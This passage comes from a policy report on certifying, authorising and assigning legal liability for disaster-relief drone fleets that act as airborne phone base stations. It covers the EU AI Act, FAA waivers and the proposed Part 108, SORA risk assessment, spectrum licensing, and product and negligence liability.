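The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, because Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that detailed aviation rules on AI must take them into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. A drone manufacturer would therefore meet most of the Act's requirements through EASA's rules, once they exist.

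The Act might apply directly because of the swarm's role in the phone network. As adopted in 2024, its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which covers public phone networks. The Act defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people's health or safety. Placement software seems to fit this definition, because its failure could leave a village without a signal and someone there unable to call an ambulance.

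The Act's introductory notes suggest a narrower reading. They describe the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors and data-centre fire-alarm controls. A flying network needs placement software to function, so on this reading the software probably isn't a safety component, though a program that detects a failed satellite link might be. That would be strange, because the more important software would face the lighter rules. The notes guide interpretation but aren't binding, so an operator can't be sure which reading a court would adopt.

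Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places critical infrastructure in the first group. If an operator's placement software did count as a safety component of the phone network, the operator would have to comply by 2 December 2027, possibly before EASA has any rules for the same software as part of an aircraft.

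### What existing certificates cover

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. On 30 December 2025, a regional office of China's civil aviation authority issued one for the E40H, the drone that the five crews flew in Guangxi. The Pudong New Area government's *Vertaxi's E40H receives world's first TC certificate for hybrid UAVs* (2026) calls the certificate the first for a hybrid-powered drone of this kind.

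The process took 17 months. The manufacturer carried out 41 compliance tests, more than 2,000 hours of ground and laboratory work, and 167 flights totalling over 480 hours, according to 环球网's *全球首个!御风未来获颁中型复合翼无人驾驶航空器型号合格证* (2026). Officials witnessed 13 of the tests, and the aircraft passed all 13 at the first attempt.

Even if nothing failed in those 480 hours, they would show only that the failure rate was below one per 160 hours. Much of the confidence in a conventional aircraft comes from analysis of its design, which flight tests then check. A learned policy offers much less to analyse, so its developer would need far more flying, or much better simulation, to justify the same confidence.

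The accounts of the certificate don't mention coordination, and in Guangxi the crews drew the routes themselves. If an operator installed a learned policy on the aircraft, the certified design would change and the authority would normally have to approve the change. The operator could instead run the policy on a separate ground computer that sends routes over the usual link. The aircraft's design would then be unchanged, because it would fly those routes in the same way as routes drawn by a crew. But a type certificate covers one aircraft at a time. Five certified E40Hs could still collide if a policy sent them to the same point, or leave a village without service even if each one flew correctly.

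Primoco, whose aircraft covered the Czech trail race, has approvals of other kinds. Its One 150 meets a NATO airworthiness standard, and the Czech aviation authority has granted a Light UAS Operator Certificate that allows flights over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre if the operator takes steps to reduce the risk. This type of certificate approves the organisation that flies the aircraft, although Defence Blog's *Czech drone certified for NATO missions* describes it as the aircraft's. The company lists restoring communications during blackouts among the aircraft's uses. Inside Unmanned Systems' *UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía and Primoco UAV SE Achieve NATO/EASA Certifications* credits the supplier's autopilot with helping the One 150 meet the safety requirements. All this is good evidence that a One 150 flies reliably, but not evidence about software that decides when one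 aircraft should take over another's callers.

European rules offer a form of approval that could be adapted to learned swarm coordination. In 2021 EASA began issuing design verification reports, which approve a drone for a particular type of use (EASA, 2021). Any European operator can then apply to its national authority to fly that drone for that purpose without another check by EASA. A report could in principle cover, for example, five aircraft flying under a specified version of the policy, over hilly country and in wind up to a stated limit, but the developer would still need evidence to support the approval.

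### Are the rules too slow?

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050. If those dates applied to relay drones, Europe would wait at least eight more years for a self-coordinating fleet. The dates may be too pessimistic, since Bezzecchi and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as near-term. But the joint committee has already spent seven years on a standard that leaves out reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that if American and European authorities demand different evidence, the cost of duplicating the work could keep useful systems out of service.

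There is a good argument for moving faster with relay drones in particular. They carry no passengers, and the FAA considers drones a suitable place to gain early experience with AI. In Guangxi the loss of phone service delayed the rescue, so a delay in approving drones that restore service could also lead to deaths.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the opposite view. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and considers software unsuitable for critical functions if nobody can follow how it works. This is a strong position when applied to a drone that only chooses between two safe places to hover.

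The lack of rules for certifying learned software doesn't prevent crews from using relay drones, which they can already fly on routes planned by people or conventional programs. Waiting for the rules delays only the extra service that learned coordination would provide, and nobody has measured that in a disaster. Even in simulation, Persson and colleagues found that learned coordination had no advantage in overall score over a good conventional planner. Few developers have tested the loss of a drone in a simulator, although they don't need a regulator's permission to do so.

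The critics have a stronger argument about uncertainty. A developer has only a draft from EASA as a guide to what evidence to collect for a learned fleet, and could spend a year on flights that no authority will accept as evidence. EASA suggests early, non-binding technical talks between developers and authorities, and a relay developer would benefit from holding them before the first test flight.

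## Permission to fly and to transmit in an emergency

Suppose a phone company wants to send five relay drones over a flooded American county tomorrow. Each is a 20-kilogram multirotor with a small base station. One pilot will supervise all five from a school car park, and most of them will be out of sight behind a ridge. The company needs permission to fly beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS), to put one pilot in charge of several aircraft, to enter airspace that the authorities have probably closed, and to transmit on phone channels from the air. Its chances of getting these permissions by tomorrow depend largely on arrangements made months ago.

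### Small drones and their waivers

Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), requires pilots to keep them below 400 feet (122 metres) and within sight, and to fly only one at a time. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists line of sight and multiple aircraft as separate rules, so the phone company needs waivers of both. A heavier drone such as the E40H falls outside Part 107.

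In the summer of 2026, the FAA issued two waivers that let one pilot fly several drones out of sight. The *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Deus X Defense, a Texas company, allows up to four drones, and the *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Ryent, in Michigan, allows six. Four is too few for a chain of five relays, but six would cover the chain and one replacement on its way to relieve a drone with a low battery.

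Both companies have to plan their routes as waypoints before take-off and confine the drones with a geofence, a virtual boundary in the software. A policy that chose new positions during the flight would break the route requirement, even if it ran on a ground computer and did not alter the autopilot. Hand-planned coordination could still work. If one spare drone stands by for five relays, the crew can plan five extra routes before take-off, one to each relay's position.

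The rule on flying over people also limits where a relay drone can hover. Deus X may pass over uninvolved people only if the drone carries a parachute, and may not loiter above them. Ryent has no relief from the rule. A relay with a range of 2 kilometres can usually hover over an empty field beside the village, unless the villagers have gathered there because it is the only dry ground.

Ryent must also ensure that one drone's failure does not disturb the others, and each drone needs an independent system for ending its flight. These are sensible precautions against a fault spreading through the fleet, but they would not have helped much at Docklands, where the wind hit every drone at once. Ryent has to file a notice to pilots at least 24 hours before flying in some controlled airspace near airports, which could already rule out a flight tomorrow morning.

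Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that the FAA typically limits each pilot to about four drones. Applicants have to show that adding drones does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, but they do not have to show that phone calls will continue if the pilot is busy with another drone.

### Faster routes for public agencies

Public agencies can get permission more easily. TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026) cites figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showing that more than 1,000 agencies had received FAA waivers by February 2026. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025) describes a waiver that lasts four years and covers flights beyond visual line of sight, day and night.

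About 87% of applicants choose a version that relies on staying low. In uncontrolled airspace they may fly at up to 200 feet (61 metres), or up to 100 feet above any obstruction within 100 feet of the drone, but never above 400 feet. A dead phone mast counts as an obstruction, so a drone could hover at 350 feet beside a 250-foot mast. Away from tall objects, an airborne base station at 200 feet may not get a signal over the nearest ridge. Agencies with approved equipment for detecting other aircraft may fly at up to 400 feet.

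This waiver assumes one pilot per drone, so five relay drones need five pilots on duty. The FAA considers other ratios case by case. A phone company can't use the waiver, and a county can't use it to fly drones borrowed from the company for a week. According to the FAA's *Public Aircraft Operations*, a public agency must own the drone or lease it exclusively for more than 90 days, and it may not fly for payment.

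The company's best chance of flying tomorrow is therefore an emergency approval under the Special Governmental Interest (SGI) process. The FAA's *Emergency Situations* lists restoring critical infrastructure as an eligible purpose. A government body must fly or sponsor the mission, according to the FAA's *Special Governmental Interest (SGI) Addendum*, so the company would need a request from, for example, the state's emergency office. The FAA can approve flights within visual line of sight in minutes. Approvals for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) take longer and typically require the FAA to close the surrounding airspace to other traffic.

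Five pilots with five drones in view could plausibly be flying by the next day. One pilot flying five drones behind a ridge probably could not, unless the company already held the right waiver. Special Governmental Interest (SGI) approval also amends a certificate the operator already has. FAA officials told Zoldi's conference audience to open their accounts and learn the process before a disaster, because too many agencies still wait until one happens.

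### Why the airspace closes

Authorities close the airspace over a disaster because helicopters and firefighting aircraft fly there at the same low heights as small drones. On 9 January 2025, during the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, a small private drone hit a water-dropping aircraft on loan from Quebec. Federal prosecutors said the drone's pilot had launched it from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire, flown it more than 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it. The collision left a hole about 8 by 15 centimetres in the aircraft's wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days while the fire burned.

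The FAA had already restricted the airspace, so the accident supports enforcing restrictions but is not evidence against authorised relief drones. It also shows how much harm a very light drone can do, and a relay drone carrying a base station would be many times heavier.

A temporary flight restriction also helps a relay operator that has permission to enter, because it removes most passing aircraft and leaves one official who knows who is flying. Deus X and Ryent both need explicit approval from whoever is responsible for the restriction, and public agencies need SGI authorisation even if they hold the four-year waiver. The official would want to know where each relay drone will hover, for how long, and how quickly it can move if a helicopter needs the space. An operator who plans the positions by hand can answer easily. If a learned policy might move any drone at any moment, the operator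 could offer only a block of airspace that the fleet will stay inside, and the block would have to be large enough for the policy to be useful.

### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to replace individual waivers with standing approvals for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives a weight limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including payload, and a ceiling of 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates.

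Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. A permit would cover lower-risk work within limits on weight, fleet size and population. A certificate would allow more, but it would take a longer review and its holder would have to run a formal safety management system. Relay drones seem to belong under the "civic interest" permit. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives that permit's limits as 25 active aircraft of up to 110 pounds (50 kilograms) each, flown under a government contract.

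That is ample for five relays and their replacements, but operators could not start quickly, because they would have to apply at least 120 days ahead, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a training company. The permit would last 24 months and normally exclude places with a group of 100 or more people within half a mile. A village the size of Shishe, with about two thousand residents, would usually exceed that limit, though emergency flights could go to more crowded areas, according to the guide.

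A permit for 25 aircraft would not let one person fly all 25. The FAA says it would judge plans for flying several drones case by case, and Pilot Institute reports that the manufacturer's manual would have to state how many aircraft one person may oversee. This number would matter a lot for a learned swarm, because the manufacturer would have to decide how many drones a person can supervise when none of them follows a route the person has seen.

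Part 108 would also move the main duties from the individual pilot to the operating organisation, with consequences for liability. An operations supervisor would answer for overall safety, and a flight coordinator would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Pilot Institute gives a limit of 50 working hours a week for such staff, which makes it possible to work out the crew for a week of continuous service. There are 168 hours in a week, so one coordinator's post takes

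168 ÷ 50 ≈ 3.4,

or at least four people. If each of the five drones needs its own coordinator, the figure is 5 × 168 ÷ 50 = 16.8, or 17 people. A county that has lost its roads will find four much more easily than 17, which is the practical case for letting one person oversee several aircraft. It doesn't depend on learning, because the same saving applies to drones on fixed routes.

The proposed Part 108 would not have permitted the flights in Guangxi, where the E40H circled at 300 to 1,000 metres, because it limits flights to 122 metres above the ground. A relay over a 300-metre ridge could still fly 422 metres above the valley floor, so the rule suits a chain of relays better than a single high aircraft. Pilot Institute says manufacturers would also have to be in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and that this would exclude the Chinese company DJI.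 The E40H would face the same obstacle because its manufacturer is also Chinese.

### Drones and helicopters that cannot see each other

The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. At present, small drones yield to all other aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) would give Part 108 drones right of way over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft was broadcasting its position, flying in the busier classes of controlled airspace, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or flying over a very densely populated area. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this, and the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask about devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

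The rule could work badly in a flooded valley. A helicopter lifting someone off a roof is not at a heliport, so if its transmitter had failed, it would have to give way to a relay drone that could not detect it. A sensible official in charge of the airspace would reverse that priority, but the drone's software would follow whatever its designers had programmed.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, by Pearl and Badgi of the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a deeper fault in the FAA's proposal. The FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast only in the busier controlled airspace or over the most crowded places. The number of people on the ground is a reasonable measure of the harm a falling drone could do, but a poor guide to its chance of hitting an aircraft. It is a worse guide in a disaster, when several helicopters may be working in an almost empty valley. *FAA Misses Congressional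 Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the pilots' association AOPA wants every BVLOS drone to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. AOPA's position is safer for relays in disaster airspace, even though the equipment adds weight and cost. Some manufacturers consider even the FAA's narrower requirement unrealistic and would rather have more crewed aircraft carry transmitters.

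The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Its text was not public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so any of these limits may have changed. The FAA missed the legal deadline of 7 December, and Ryan reports that the rule was still under review the next morning. Operators who wait for it take a risk, because the proposal would stop the FAA from granting new BVLOS waivers under Part 107. DLA Piper (2025) found that industry groups wanted a clear way for existing waiver holders to move to the new rule.

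| American route | Who can use it | Drones per pilot or coordinator | Main difficulty for five relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deus X waiver | Its holder | 4 | Too few drones; no hovering over people |
| Ryent waiver | Its holder | 6 | No relief for flight over people |
| Public-safety waiver | Government agencies | 1 | Five pilots at a time |
| SGI approval | Agencies and those they sponsor | Decided for each case | Slower for BVLOS |
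| Part 108 permit (proposed) | Operators with a government contract | Depends on the aircraft and FAA approval | 120 days' notice |

### Europe's risk assessment

In the European Union a drone under 25 kilograms that stays in sight and below 120 metres can usually fly in the "open" category without prior authorisation. Five relays behind a ridge belong in the "specific" category, which means that the operator normally needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. The usual method is SORA, the specific operations risk assessment, which works roughly as follows:

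1. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In the current version, a drone up to 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second scores 4 over farmland with 5 to 50 people per square kilometre, and 6 over a town with 500 to 5,000.
2. Precautions such as a parachute can lower that score.
3. The operator rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft on a scale from a to d.
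4. A table combines the two results into an assurance level from I to VI.
5. The operator shows that the drone, the crew and the procedures meet the safety objectives for that level, and that a drone which strays won't endanger a neighbouring area.

In quiet, low-level rural airspace, rated b, the farmland flight is at level III and the town flight is at level V. EASA expects a type certificate at level V, so the same drone might be acceptable over the farms but not over the town, unless precautions lower the score.

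SORA rates ground and air risk separately, as Pearl and Badgi want the FAA to do. A disaster can quickly make both ratings wrong, because people may crowd into a school that the population map shows as almost empty, and helicopters may fill airspace that is normally quiet. An operator preparing a SORA assessment in advance should therefore cover evacuation centres and heavy helicopter traffic.

The ground-risk score in the first step does not rise with the number of drones. The operator has to justify a plan for one pilot and five aircraft mainly through the objectives for crew training and control design, which require evidence that someone has evaluated the risk of human error. Docklands would be a good test case for whether the pilot could find the wind speed, select the whole fleet and stop it in time.

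State emergency services may not need any of this. The EU's main aviation law excludes search and rescue, firefighting, police work and "similar activities" when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, carries them out in the public interest. National rules apply instead, and they vary. Restoring phone service is not on the list, though flying a relay for a fire brigade during a rescue would probably count as a similar activity. A phone company restoring its own network without such a request would have a weaker claim to the exemption. Some holders of a Light UAS Operator Certificate, the approval that Primoco has, can authorise their own flights within set limits, so they could also start quickly.

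### China and Japan

China's drone regulations, in force since 2024, normally require an operator to apply by noon on the day before a flight that needs approval. Disaster relief has a faster procedure. Operators can fly small drones in some low airspace without applying, but swarm flights need approval even there. The Guangxi crews flew at the authorities' request, which presumably made permission easier to get.

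Japan requires permission or approval for flights above 150 metres, over densely populated districts or out of sight. It exempts search and rescue by public bodies and by those acting at their request. The government can also declare emergency airspace in which other drones may not fly. A phone company working for a prefecture could therefore be exempt from much of the usual procedure, but it would still need the right to use its transmitter.

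### Permission to transmit

A base station in the air can disturb phone service far beyond the area it serves. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is about

3.6 × √h,

where h is the transmitter's height in metres. From a 30-metre mast that is 20 kilometres, and from a drone at 120 metres it is 39, so the drone has four times as much ground in view. Buildings, trees and hills also weaken a signal near the ground much faster than open air does. In open air the power falls with the square of the distance, and near the ground it often falls with about the fourth power. Between 2 and 20 kilometres, the mast's signal then drops by a factor of 10,000 and the drone's by only 100. If both were equally strong at 2 kilometres, the drone's signal would be a hundred times stronger on an open hillside at 20.

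A drone's signal can interfere with phones on the ground that are using a surviving mast on the same channel. Phones in the air can also interfere with masts, because their signals reach many masts at once. The FCC banned the use of cellular phones aboard aircraft in flight for this reason in 1991. Low power and antennas that point downwards reduce the interference, and there is little to interfere with where every mast has failed. The difficult cases are at the edge of a blackout, where AT&T put its drone in Puerto Rico.

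A phone company usually already holds licences for its channels, but these may not cover a transmitter on an aircraft. A fleet that serves customers of every network also needs agreement from the other companies or the regulator, and the satellite terminal needs its own licence. According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would bar drones from using control links in the unlicensed bands, which include those used by ordinary Wi-Fi, within a mile of a group of ten or more people. That would exclude many cheap drones from any village.

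Flight and radio permissions can also conflict. Under its waiver, Ryent may not use a transmitter that has only an experimental authorisation from the FCC. Loon's balloons served Puerto Rico in 2017 under that kind of licence. A waiver like Ryent's might therefore not allow a company to fly a new airborne base station that it was testing under an experimental licence.

The Tokyo researchers held their trial with Oulu in Finland because Japan limits 5G transmission from the air. Japan does allow some flying transmitters, such as SoftBank's relay over Wajima. But engineers who can't test in Japan can't measure interference among the masts, valleys and phones that their system would encounter in an earthquake there.

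### Exempt in the emergency, or approve beforehand?

The main argument for exemptions is that a regulator who has never seen a relay fleet can't assess one properly in an hour, so a strict rule may have the same effect as refusing permission. Pearl and Badgi argue that line-of-sight rules hampered some of the most useful drone flights after Hurricane Helene, such as those along miles of flooded highway, but they don't say how many flights operators cancelled or delayed.

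Waiting for approval delays a crew only if it is otherwise ready to fly. The first Guangdong crews were on the road until two in the morning, so an official could have taken three hours to clear the airspace without holding them up. A three-week approval would have delayed them, but most of the work that takes weeks, such as checking the aircraft, the training and the lost-link procedure, does not depend on where the flood is and can be done in advance.

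Exemptions also tend to move risk onto people who have no say in it. John Meehan of the FAA told the conference that agencies regularly ask for waivers that "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders, while describing the waivers as safety measures. A relay operator has a better argument than most because the people under the drone need the phone service, but a helicopter crew overhead benefits less from it and could suffer greater harm.

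An emergency is an especially bad time for a learned policy's first flight. If an authority waived the usual checks, the fleet would fly without them just when conditions are most likely to differ from those in training and the crew has little attention to spare. Hand-planned drones that have flown the same procedure in drills are much better candidates for quick approval.

It makes sense to approve the operator, aircraft, crew ratio and radio equipment in advance, so that only the place and time need approval on the day. American agencies already get most of this from the four-year waiver and SGI approval. They lack a standard way to put one pilot in charge of several relays, and the waiver does not authorize the base station to transmit. Even with all of these approvals, aviation authorities would not check whether anyone could make a call. A county could do so through the government contract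 in the Part 108 proposal, by requiring test calls from every village and a report whenever a village lost service.

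## Who is legally liable when the network fails

Suppose a council has the necessary approvals and sends three relay drones into a flooded valley, two to hover over a town and one over a hamlet. The policy controlling them is rewarded for the number of phones served, so in the evening it moves the hamlet's drone to the town, where it can connect another 200 phones instead of the hamlet's 60. On the way, the drone meets a headwind, which the developer's training simulator did not include. It runs out of power at the edge of the town, falls and breaks a passer-by's shoulder. Ten minutes later, a woman in the hamlet has a heart attack. Her husband tries to call an ambulance but has no signal, and she dies.

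The passer-by can sue several people and, in some countries, does not have to prove that any of them was at fault. The husband may have no claim against anyone. No court appears to have decided a case about a learned relay swarm, so a judge would have to apply general law on aircraft, products and phone networks.

### Seven possible defendants

In this example, a small software firm developed the policy, and another company made the aircraft. An integrator combined the two with a base station and a runtime guard. An operator flies the fleet with one supervising pilot. A phone company provides the channels and the core network, and the council ordered the mission. One company can fill several of these roles, as AT&T does when it flies drones to restore its own service.

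| Possible defendant | What the passer-by might allege | What the husband might allege |
|---|---|---|
| Policy developer | It trained the policy without headwinds | It chose a reward that neglects small places |
| Aircraft maker | The battery gauge read too high | Probably nothing |
| Integrator | It set the guard's battery reserve too low | It included no alarm for a village losing its signal |
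| Operator | It flew in winds it had never tested | It had no replacement relay ready |
| Supervising pilot | The pilot missed the low battery | The pilot did not stop the relay from leaving |
| Phone company | Probably nothing, unless it owns the drone | It sent no other equipment to the hamlet |
| Council | It hired the operator without checking its record | It did not tell the operator to keep the hamlet covered |

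### A drone that falls on someone

Section 76 of the UK's *Civil Aviation Act 1982* makes an aircraft's owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for injury or damage the aircraft causes on the ground while flying, taking off or landing. The passer-by only has to show that the relay caused the injury. The section also covers objects that fall from an aircraft, such as the base station that came loose in Namuduri's test. Strict liability does not apply if the victim's own negligence contributed to the harm.

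If the operator had hired the relay drones for a week, the hire firm would still be strictly liable as their owner. Liability passes to the hirer only if the hire is for more than 14 days and the owner supplies no crew. Many relief missions are shorter than that, so a hire firm could have to pay for an accident on a flight it did not control. The owner can recover the money from anyone else who was legally at fault.

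The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed these rules for drones. Its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) concludes that strict liability will continue to work for both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. This seems right for the passer-by, because the injury is the same whether a person, an ordinary program or a trained policy chose the route.

Most American states require proof of negligence when an aircraft injures someone on the ground, though a few impose strict liability. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a claim over damage from a military sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held that people cannot sue the federal government for damages under strict liability. Someone hit by a federal relay drone would therefore have to prove negligence, even in a state with strict liability for private aircraft.

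A negligence claim requires a duty to take care, a failure to take it, and harm that the failure caused. Anyone flying a drone over people owes them such a duty. It is harder to show what the defendant should have done differently. If one of the Docklands drones had hit a spectator, the recording of the pilot saying that nobody had measured the wind at show height would have been powerful evidence.

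A pilot supervising a learned fleet is harder to blame, because missing one bad decision is not necessarily careless when the policy makes ten a second. The passer-by could more reasonably blame the operator for putting one person in charge of a fleet nobody could supervise, or the developer for leaving out headwinds. If the pilot was negligent, the operator would normally have to pay for that too, since employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work.

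The Law Commission would continue to treat anyone who can intervene in a flight as its remote pilot, even if the aircraft normally flies itself. It rejected a separate role of "flight supervisor", partly because the role would be hard to distinguish from that of a pilot. If the authorities allow one person to fly several aircraft, the Commission wants the rules to define that person explicitly as the pilot of all of them. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene, and more responsibility then moves to the operator.

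A relay could cross that line in mid-flight when a ridge blocks its control link. The Commission recommends that, if the authorities permit such switches, the rules state who is responsible before, during and after each one. America's proposed Part 108 is simpler because it would give the operating organisation the main duties throughout. The Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026. The government was due to give an interim response within six months but does not appear to have published one.

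### Software as a defective product

In the EU, the passer-by could also claim under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. A manufacturer must pay for an injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

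Software now counts as a product however the customer receives it, so the policy developer is a manufacturer. Running the policy on a ground computer instead of the drone may avoid a change to the aircraft's certified design, but the developer is still subject to product liability. The integrator is liable for the whole system, including the policy, and the passer-by can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as the E40H's is, the importer is also liable.

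Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a trained policy this way would not be liable, but an integrator that builds the policy into a commercial system would be.

Operators can become manufacturers too. The definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use, so it covers a phone company that trains its own policy. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product without the maker's consent and then puts it into service. Where safety law sets no other test, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Retraining a policy to fly farther from home on the same battery could be a substantial change.

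Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Under the Directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Most relay policies don't learn in flight. A fixed policy can still be unsafe in unfamiliar weather, but the general test of expected safety covers that.

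A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a developer releases an update that improves coverage but makes relays head home too late, it is liable for that version even if the original was safe. It might also be liable if the policy was still based on the performance of new batteries as the real ones aged, and the developer could have corrected this but didn't.

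### Evidence and presumptions

The passer-by does not have the flight logs or the developer's training records for the policy. Once the passer-by has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, since a judge could learn little from a file of 100,000 network weights.

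The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Several presumptions make this easier.

| What happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Relay example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose | A defect | The operator of a policy it trained itself won't release the logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The drone lacks a recorder that the law requires |
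| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | A relay drops out of a calm sky |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | A policy that ignores headwinds leaves a relay without power |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Nobody can tell which of the policy's inputs led to the fall |

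The last presumption will probably matter most for learned systems. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI works or why it makes proof difficult. They still have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a crash alone may not be enough if it happened in a storm that could have brought down any drone.

A manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and the logs can help companies as well as claimants. If a replay of the flight shows that the policy ordered the relay home in time but the guard overrode it, the developer has a good defence and the integrator is more exposed to liability.

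The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Testing a policy a million times without finding a fault does not prove this. Bak and Tran's backward search, for example, found dangers that random simulations had missed. If researchers have published a method that would have found the fault, the developer can hardly say it was undiscoverable. Some countries do not allow this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, gives Finland as an example.

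The Directive covers injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property, unless that property is used only for work. A rescue helicopter's crew could therefore claim for injuries from a collision with a relay, but the company that owned the helicopter would need another legal basis to recover repair costs.

### Which products the new law covers

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old rules still covered only products from before that date, so neither seemed to cover a product launched on 9 December. Reed Smith reports that a correction has changed the wording to "after December 8".

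A drone sold in 2025 stays under the old rules, but a learned control policy sold for it in 2027 comes under the new ones. If the manufacturer substantially modifies the drone through a software update, the drone counts as a new product from the date of the update.

EU countries also had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve others had drafts. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. One private person normally cannot sue another under a directive until it is part of national law. A passer-by in a country that missed the deadline might therefore have to rely on older law, or sue the state for the delay.

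The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had influenced what the system did. That would have helped in a claim against an operator that had not made or modified the policy. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members were in favour, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not itself compensate an injured person. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the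 Italian socialist member Brando Benifei discussed how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system, a problem that the seven defendants here illustrate on a small scale.

The UK still uses product liability rules from 1987. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), which sets out the terms of a review, calls them "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission's *Product liability* proposals, open for comment until 14 January 2027, would count software and AI systems as products and let courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. Meanwhile, a British passer-by can claim from the aircraft's owner, so the shortcomings of the product liability rules matter most if the owner can't pay.

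### When the call does not get through

The husband must first show that someone had a duty to keep the hamlet connected. English law rarely holds people liable for failing to help. In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a public board repaired a broken sea wall so badly that a farm stayed flooded for 178 days instead of about 14. The farmer lost because the board had not added to the damage the flood would have done anyway.

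The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police officers put a warning sign beside an icy road after an accident, then removed it and left. Another driver soon skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both men. The claim failed because the police had not made the road more dangerous than they found it. On this reasoning, a relay that serves the hamlet for a day and then leaves has not made the residents worse off than they were after the flood.

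The husband would have a better case if the relay had made things worse. If a charity had offered the hamlet a backpack station and the council turned it down because a relay was coming, the council could be liable for preventing that help, provided it knew the charity would otherwise have restored service. A promise could also create a duty, for example if the operator told residents that the relay would stay until Friday, so the couple decided not to leave. China Mobile's text messages in Henan, which told people that the service was temporary, would therefore have been sensible legally as well as practically.

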